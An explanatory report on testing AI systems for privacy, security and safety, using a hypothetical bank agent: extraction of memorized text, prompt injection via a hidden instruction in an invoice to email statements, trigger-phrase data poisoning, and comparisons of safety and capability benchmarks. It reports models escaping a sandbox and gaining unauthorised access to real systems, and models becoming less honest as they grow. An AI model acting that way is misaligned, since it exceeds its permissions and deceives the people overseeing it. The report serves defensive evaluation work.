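Short passages cause the same problem. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it. When the model had to produce the next 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right, but also about 1.8% of the new ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent leakage would therefore have appeared even if the model had never seen the passages. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training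 passages and one of the 5,000 new ones, which turned out to have been in the training data.

Testers can also use the matched text to set a threshold. They score each passage by the probability that the model would produce it, then compare the suspect passage with N passages that the model never saw. If m of those score at least as high as the suspect passage, the p-value is (1 + m)/(N + 1). With 999 comparison passages, a suspect passage that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.001, the probability that an unseen passage would rank first by chance. A false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 comparison passages.

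This works only as well as the comparison text matches the training text. Entries from 2024 may describe events not covered in the model's training data, which would make them harder to predict and make the false-positive rate look too low. New text can also quote old text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the comparison book for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove those passages. The bank could get a nearly perfect match by holding back 1,000 chats at random before training, since those would differ from the training chats only by chance.

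A test can find good evidence that a model memorized a text even when no one could extract it. Cooper and colleagues found such evidence for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, another open model. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, and this is the more useful figure for a privacy test. A passage that just met the threshold for evidence of memorization had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to see it.

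Exact matching can also miss real leaks. If a customer's address comes out as "14 Mill Rd" instead of "14 Mill Road", the bank has still leaked it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An older open model had a 14% chance of continuing one passage exactly, but at least a 36% chance of producing either the exact text or one of two close variants. The most likely continuation was one of the variants, so a test that checked only the most likely continuation for an exact match would have recorded no leak. Allowing small differences raised OLMo 2 32B's measured leak rate on Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

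Commercial systems have safeguards against this kind of leak, but they don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. In one run on each, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only long stretches of nearly identical text, so the predictability of the wording can't explain much of the match.

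The figures can't be used to rank the four systems, because the researchers used different settings for each. They also tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an open model was already known to have memorized heavily, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The results are weak evidence about the bank's chats, because a best-seller probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in quotation, while a customer's chat may appear once.

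If an extraction test recovers nothing, a different prompt might still extract data, or the model might have memorized the data in a way that the test doesn't detect. The bank could report that a particular procedure recovered none of its chats, but not that the model contains none of them.

### Who was in the training data

Whether someone's record was in a model's training data can itself be sensitive information. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on their loans, anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had missed payments.

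To test for this, researchers run an attack on records they know were in the training data (members) and on similar records that weren't (non-members). The table gives invented results for two attacks, each run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Overall accuracy | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| Attack B | 20 | 1 | 51% | 95% |

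Attack A has higher accuracy, the ordinary performance score, but it is wrong too often to be reliable for any particular person. Attack B is barely more accurate than a coin toss overall, yet it exposes 20 people with almost complete certainty. Researchers therefore usually report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Attack B finds 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues note that their field generally considers falsely claiming memorization worse than missing it, which also favours a strict limit on false positives.

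The false-positive rate matters even more outside the laboratory, where most people aren't in the training data. If one person in 100 is, Attack A's flags are right 1.5% of the time and Attack B's 17%. An attacker would then need a false-positive rate well below 0.1% to be sure of a flag.

### Instructions hidden in documents

The bank's agent reads letters, statements and web pages that other people wrote, and any of them could contain a prompt injection. A customer might upload a builder's invoice without knowing that it contains hidden text telling the agent to email her last three statements to an outside address. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the European security company NVISO, explains that this is hard to prevent because a language model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of the invoice as a single stream of tokens, and has no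 reliable way to tell which parts it should obey.

An injection can be direct, in the user's own message, or indirect, in material that the system reads. Most of what an agent reads comes through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 but higher rates for attacks that came through these channels.

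OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, describes how to measure a system's resistance to attacks. Testers collect known attacks, adapt them to the system and pair each with a check for whether it worked. They send the attacks through the same filters, tools and permissions that real users have, and run each one several times. The check should cover what happened as well as what the agent wrote. In the invoice example, it would include looking for an outgoing email, because the agent could write a refusal after sending the statements.

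An agent that can't open uploaded files would pass every test of prompt injection through documents, just as a model that refuses everything passes a refusal test. OWASP therefore recommends "positive testing", which checks that the system still does its normal work and that its filters don't flag too many harmless inputs.

Testers learn most by recording three rates: how often the agent completes a task when the document is clean, how often it completes the customer's task when the document contains an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. A weak agent can have a low attack success rate because it can't use the email tool, and then the first rate will probably be low too. An agent that stops working whenever it sees something suspicious will do well on the first and third rates but badly on the second. The bank might be happy with that, as long as the agent tells the customer why it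 stopped.

### When the attacker tries again

If attack attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A score of 99% would be excellent in a performance test, but if a system blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same formula gives a coding model's pass@k, where extra attempts benefit the user rather than an attacker.

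Real attack attempts often aren't independent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 included a setting in which a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 98% after 20 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others, so repeated attempts soon left only the hard ones unbroken.

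Later models did far better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5 resisted injections better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. OpenAI similarly describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

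The bank can't tell from a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts what the rate would be after 200. If 2% of the scenarios always break and the rest never do, the rate stays at 2.0%. If every scenario has the same small chance of breaking on each attempt, the rate rises to about 24%. Without results for each scenario, or for a larger number of attempts, the bank can only say that 200 attempts of the same kind would give a rate between these two. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often.

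Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule, that is consistent with attacks succeeding up to 2.3% of the time, if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, but they can't be, because attackers will invent new ones. NVISO describes a team that tested its chatbot against known ways of extracting its hidden instructions. Two days after launch, a user extracted them with a slight variation that the tests didn't include.

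### Leaks between users

One customer's data can also reach another customer without any hidden instructions. The agent may search a shared store of documents and retrieve a page from another customer's complaint. OWASP advises testing the search tool separately from the model, by querying it with different users' credentials and checking the results. If the tool returns a page that the user has no right to see, the system fails even if the model doesn't use the page, because a later model might.

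Deletion also needs testing, because the agent may still find a letter in the search index or a temporary copy after the bank removes it at a customer's request. Testers can delete a document and then search for it. The index stores each passage as a list of numbers that may preserve much of its meaning, so testers can also check whether someone who steals the index could reconstruct the text.

Data security tests can give stronger evidence than tests of the model because much of what they cover is ordinary software. NVISO notes that conventional testing still works for login checks, input and output filters, and rate limits. A permission check that correctly refuses a request will keep refusing it unless somebody changes the code or the settings.

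### The model and the computers around it

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. Testers usually report a list of weaknesses, with the severity of each and the steps to reproduce it. They may not report the percentage of attacks the system resisted, since one serious weakness can be enough for a thief. For AI agents, OWASP also wants testers to report how often each attack works, because an agent may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth.

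OWASP divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers.

| Layer | What testers try to do |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | Turn the agent away from its task |
| Tools | Make a tool do something that the user has no right to do |
| Infrastructure | Find exposed passwords and keys, or alter the logs |
| Messages between agents | Change a message, or pose as another agent |

Testers can check the tools without the model by sending requests directly to the software that controls access. Version B of the bank's agent would fail this test, because its lookup tool opens the account for any number it receives. The bank might respond by adding an instruction never to open a stranger's account. An injection can override a rule that exists only in the model's instructions, so OWASP wouldn't accept this as a fix, and the bank would have to change the tool.

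A thief may copy a model's weights or use its answers to train an imitation. Access controls and penetration tests deal mainly with copying. To test the risk of imitation, testers can train an imitation themselves and measure how closely it matches the original. An imitation is valuable to a thief in itself, and it also lets an attacker prepare attacks in private, where the bank's limits on repeated attempts don't apply.

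Testers also have to decide when to stop. A performance test ends when the model has answered all the questions. For attacks that try to fool a model with altered inputs, OWASP advises testers to keep searching for as long as the likely attacker would be able and willing to. If the bank expects attacks from an expert with several days to spare, it learns very little from an afternoon of failed attempts. Testers who report no successful attacks should therefore state who tried, for how long and with what access.

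### Poisoned data

An attacker who can change a model's training data may be able to change how the model behaves. Researchers call this data poisoning. OWASP recommends checking for it with a performance test. The bank would run a fixed set of requests with known good answers and look for unexpected changes in the results. This works well for catching poisoning that makes the model worse in general.

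A performance test is much less likely to catch poisoning with a trigger. Suppose someone adds a few dozen fake chats to the 50,000, and the model learns to approve any transfer when a message contains a certain phrase. If none of the bank's 400 test requests contains the phrase, the agent will still settle 93% of them. Running the requests another 50 times wouldn't help. Records of where each chat came from and who could edit the collection would be better evidence than a score.

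Attackers can also poison the documents that an agent looks up, without access to its training. Testers can measure this risk by adding or editing a document with only the access a real attacker would have, such as permission to edit an internal wiki. They then check whether the document turns up in the agent's searches and whether it changes the agent's answers.

### Where security and safety tests meet

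Prompt injection is a problem of both data security and safety, because an outsider attacks the system but the harm depends on what the model does with the hidden instructions. Anthropic's September system card, its report on tests of a new model, covers prompt injection under "agentic safety" and the model's own hacking skill in a separate chapter. The safeguard tests described earlier also use repeated attempts by skilled attackers, but they measure whether a user can get help that the model should refuse, whereas the user in the invoice example is the victim.

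Sometimes the model itself breaches security. The same system card describes an external test in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a closed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A security tester would report the flaw, while a safety evaluator would report that the model exploited it without permission. Fixing the flaw would protect those files but wouldn't change what the model tends to do when it finds another one.

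Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cyber tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as severe. OWASP's advice to report untested areas as findings would help with this kind of gap only where testers know they have left something out.

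## Performance and safety scores compared on the same models

Suppose the bank replaced the model in its agent with a newer one that scores higher on every performance test. The new agent might be safer because it makes fewer mistakes, or more dangerous because it can do more with the transfer tool. Researchers can check which is more common by giving the same models both kinds of test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of models in *Safetywashing* to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability.

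### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

They then reduced the 12 scores to a single capability score for each model, called the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spreads the models out as much as possible when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others.

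Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

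The team reported correlations as percentages and treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the table, a higher score on each benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
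| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Deciding alike for people of different age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
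| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call presenting gains in capability as gains in safety "safetywashing". It can be unintentional, since a safety team may sincerely describe everything it works on as safety research.

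People's preferences may now track capability even more closely. Ren and colleagues found a 62.1% correlation between capability and ratings on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 between the site's ratings and a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, across 53 models.

The scoring rule can determine whether a test tracks capability. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and always has 60% confidence scores 0.24, even though its calibration is perfect. A strong model that is right 95% of the time but always has 100% confidence is overconfident,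 yet it scores 0.05. Across models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

### What a high or low correlation means

A safety test can be useful even if its scores closely track capability, because competence prevents some accidents. If the bank's agent misreads an account number, it may send a customer's rent to a stranger. A more capable model would probably make this mistake less often, and the bank would want to know that. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but they object to developers taking credit for safety work when the improvement came from general ability. A developer could answer this objection by testing the same model before and after safety training, but Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice would last once a benchmark became popular.

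A low correlation with capability scores doesn't make a safety test good. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero, and smaller amounts of noise also lower the correlation. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two tests' reliabilities (how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself). If the capability score is perfectly reliable and the safety test has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.57. An unreliable safety test can therefore seem more distinct from capability than it is.

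WMDP's strong negative result comes from its scoring. The benchmark tests dangerous knowledge and gives a higher safety score for fewer right answers, so it is a capability test with the sign reversed. It would be no use for safetywashing, because a bigger model would score worse, but it measures little that is independent of capability.

Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences. If 26 models all scored between 90% and 91% on a safety test, their order could match the capability ranking exactly, but making a model more capable would barely raise its safety score. The paper used "slope" alongside correlation, and a reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which summarised the work, asked what the term meant.

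### Whether safety tests agree with one another

If safety benchmarks measure something distinct from capability, those that claim to measure the same thing should rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed with each other, but benchmarks of refusal often didn't, nor did those of bias or of the detection of unsafe content. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group.

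One of their examples is BBQ, a test of bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. Desai and colleagues caution that benchmarks may agree weakly because the concept they measure has several parts, not necessarily because a test is badly made.

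In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues used results from 134 models to look for the abilities behind eight safety benchmarks. A single "safety ability" explained only 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly. Three abilities explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling requests whose harm depends on context. Stricter models did worse at answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a trade-off that averaging the eight scores would hide.

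The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the organisation's dashboard, which ranks models separately on capability and on a Risk Index, an average of six tests of hazardous behaviour. Separate rankings would stop a gain in capability from hiding a loss in safety, but a bank worried about one kind of harm would still need the six individual results, because the average could hide a poor result on one test.

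Agreement may be even weaker for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

Safety benchmarks sometimes disagree because they score responses differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) scored the prompts from each of five benchmarks with all five scoring methods. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts did. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy or hate, where more depends on context.

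### Four agent-safety benchmarks on the same models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models that nine organisations released in 2024 and 2025.

- R-Judge gives the model 571 records of what other agents did and asks whether each is safe or unsafe.
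- InjecAgent hides instructions in the material that an agent's tools return, and the team used 300 of its tasks.
- AgentHarm sets 44 harmful jobs and measures how much of each one the model completes.
- AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, but the team had results for only five models, too few to support a conclusion.

Eighteen models had results on the first three benchmarks. The table shows five of them, with each model's rank among the 18 in brackets. The R-Judge column shows specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly labels safe. GPQA is the graduate-level science test.

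| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) | 30% |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 (16th) | 0.31 (18th) | 0.39 (14th) | 50% |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (18th) | 44% |

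A bank that chose a model by its AgentHarm score alone would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which was almost the worst at ignoring hidden instructions. Incompetence may partly explain why it ranked first, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful job as safe, and this small model gave unusable output on 61% of the InjecAgent tasks. The benchmarks can disagree and still be valid because they test different behaviours, but one can't replace another.

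Two tests of similar behaviour did agree. AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, after the team adjusted for capability measured with GPQA and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge). The plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at simulated customer service, +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. After the team adjusted for capability, none of the three main safety benchmarks had a detectable association with success at customer service. But the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so this is weak evidence that no association exists.

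### A model that always answers "unsafe"

R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall (R) is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A program that labels every record "unsafe" would catch all the unsafe ones, so its recall would be 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision would be 0.527 and its F1 would be 2(0.527)/(1.527) = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

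Llama-3.1-8B, one of the real models, behaved much like this program. It called 96% of the safe records unsafe, yet its F1, calculated from its published results, is about 0.70. o3-mini had almost the same F1, 0.702, but it recognised 97% of the safe records and missed almost half of the unsafe ones. If a bank used these models to detect fraud, Llama-3.1-8B would treat nearly every customer as a fraudster, while o3-mini would let a lot of fraud through.

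F1 gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model gets right. The program scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss, while Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.52 and o3-mini 0.76. Specificity alone would give no credit for recognising unsafe records, so a program that always answered "safe" would score 1.

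How closely R-Judge seems to track capability also depends on the metric. Its F1 scores had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, but its specificity scores, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only +0.16.

### Small and related sets of models

Wang and colleagues at first had both R-Judge and AgentHarm results for only seven models. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64, which suggested that models with fewer false alarms were also more willing to do harmful work, and that developers would have to trade one kind of safety for another. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

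If two scores are unrelated and the models are independent, about 95% of samples will have a correlation within ±tanh(1.96/√(n − 3)), where n is the number of models and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. This range is roughly ±0.75 for seven models, ±0.47 for 18 and ±0.27 for 53. The trade-off found across seven models was well within the range expected by chance.

Models are also less independent than the formula assumes, because those from one developer often share training data and safety methods. Leaving out one developer at a time changed the correlation from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. On blackmail and leaks, the more capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be safer (+0.59 and +0.71), while Mistral's four models ranked in exactly the opposite order on safety as on capability (−1.00), which would happen by chance one time in 24.

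Testing the same models more often doesn't solve this problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, which gave 100 pairs of scores. Models with higher MMLU scores seemed to resist attacks better, with a correlation of −0.47 between MMLU and attack success. After the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03.

Release dates can create a correlation too, since newer models usually have both more ability and more recent safety training. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) separates general capability from this shared trend by adjusting each benchmark score for the model's release date. The same adjustment would help when comparing capability with safety scores. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, but the change could be due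 to chance.

### More capable models that aren't safer

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected earlier findings on how risks change as models grow. Larger models tended to be better calibrated but more sycophantic, and the evidence was mixed on whether they were easier to jailbreak. Most of the studies compared only two to five model sizes from one family.

Honesty doesn't seem to improve with model size. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models will state something they believe is false when a prompt pressures them to. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more factually accurate (a correlation of +0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

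A more capable agent can do more harm because it fails less often. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a harmful rate of 79.6%, compared with 72.4% for the older DeepSeek-V3. But the older model failed to find any workable approach in 26.1% of cases, and the newer one in only 13.8%. If none of those failures were also counted as harmful, the harmful share of the remaining cases fell from 98% to 92%. So the newer model may have been slightly less likely to cause harm when it found a workable approach, even though its overall harmful rate was higher.

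*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that 15 models give to people with few real options. Its 400 messages are based on human rights reports. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, and a model that overlooks the ban might tell her to apply for an emergency visa. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several measures, including whether the person could act on the advice and whether it would be safe to follow. The paper calls the first measure "Capability", meaning what the user is able to do rather than the model's general ability.

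Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't necessarily safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether the person could act on the advice (3.63 against 2.92), but slightly lower on safety (2.86 against 2.95). GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest score for advice the person could act on, 4.17, but scored 3.08 on safety.

In the full table of results, the rank correlation between usable advice and safety is about +0.87 across all 15 models, because the weakest models did badly on both. Among the eight models with the most usable advice, it is only about +0.17. A buyer would therefore learn little about safety from the usable-advice scores of leading models, but a lot when comparing a leading model with a very weak one. Even the +0.87 may be too high, because the same AI judge gave both scores to each answer and may have scored generally impressive answers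 higher on both.

A high safety score may also come from something other than the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but only because a filter on the developers' services blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. The bank would get that protection only if its agent's prompts went through the same filter.

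## Evidence from real work, real users and incidents

The benchmark scores compared so far came from tasks that testers wrote. But the bank's customers will leave out the date of the payment, misread the reply, or ask about a rule that changed last week. To find out how models handle this, researchers can give them work that somebody needs, watch people use a model, check the answers of products already in use, or investigate when something goes wrong.

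### Work that somebody needs

Epoch AI, the research group that publishes a widely used capability index, also tests models on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even expensive benchmarks, built by experts from realistic job tasks, are a poor way to predict which jobs AI can do. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried giving his own tasks to AI. It failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

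Epoch has since turned the idea into a regular test, using tasks that its staff often do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the context and use the tools that an employee would, and graders hold its work to the standard they expect of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness. Testers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

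In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points in the marking scheme. In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again with people grading the work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task.

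A score of 82% is compatible with a complete failure to meet the standard, because a report can earn most of the points and still be unusable if it misses the main finding. Hong found that models tended to struggle to identify the main finding. In research tasks, they also reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempt. Two Claude models, however, performed at the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an AI judge might have given much higher scores.

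The 17-point gap suggests that the two leading models aren't interchangeable, at least for Epoch's work, though a buyer who looked only at the index would have thought they were. But hand grading is slow, so these tests tend to have few tasks. If a test had ten tasks, and the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about 14 points, and a 17-point lead would only just count as a real difference. The grading also reflects one employer's standard, so the bank would have no reason to expect the same gap on lost cards.

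A larger test produced similar results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each AI result with the work a client paid a professional to produce, and count the project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 16.1% of 240 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The margin of error on the top score is just under 5 percentage points.

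The best score had been 2.5% eight months earlier. A company that decided to ignore AI for freelance work because of that result would have been relying on a figure that was soon too low by a factor of six. Work tests cost much more to repeat than benchmarks, so their results are more likely to be out of date when somebody uses them.

Both tests also measure whether a model can do the whole job, but not how much time a person would save by correcting the model's draft. The bank could measure this cheaply in a two-week trial. The agent would draft replies to real customer messages without sending them, while staff answered as usual. Supervisors would then mark both sets of replies without knowing which was which, and staff would record how long they took to correct the drafts.

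### People using chatbots for medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, is a randomized study of chatbots as medical advisers. Andrew Bean, who led the study, also led the review of benchmark validity described earlier. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models or to a control group that could use any source. They also gave the same scenarios to the models directly.

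| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants given a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Bean, Payne and colleagues say the public is better off with online searches or their own judgement.

The study is designed like an uplift study, but it tests a helpful use instead of a harmful one. It separates the models' knowledge from the effect of the conversation, which a benchmark does not do. The models could identify nearly all the conditions on their own, so most of the 60-point drop must have come from the conversation. They got the course of action wrong more than four times in ten even without a person involved, so better models might help there.

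According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. They also found that simulated conversations didn't predict the problem. Chatbot tests in which another AI model plays the user, as τ-bench does with its airline customers, may therefore miss it. If the bank tests its agent with simulated customers, they will probably describe their problems more completely than real ones do.

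The three models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, all from spring 2024, about a year before Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) released an early version of the paper and nearly two years before the journal published it. None of them worked through a problem at length before answering, as leading models did by December 2026. The study is therefore good evidence that a high score on medical questions doesn't guarantee useful advice, but weak evidence about how much a current chatbot helps. To do much better, a newer model would have to get the missing symptoms out of the user, because knowing more about the conditions would add little. Only a new trial with people can show whether a newer model does this.

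The participants were also not ill and worked from a page of text. Somebody with a real headache can add details that the text leaves out, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The study could count bad decisions, but nobody came to harm, so it can't show how often a bad answer would lead to a bad outcome.

### Checking products that people already use

Auditors can also send questions to products already in use. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI products answer common questions from voters. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the test covered 151,872 answers across 63 closely fought races.

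McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about 14% of seven chatbots' answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The overall rate therefore describes none of them well, and a voter's risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer depended mostly on which chatbot she used.

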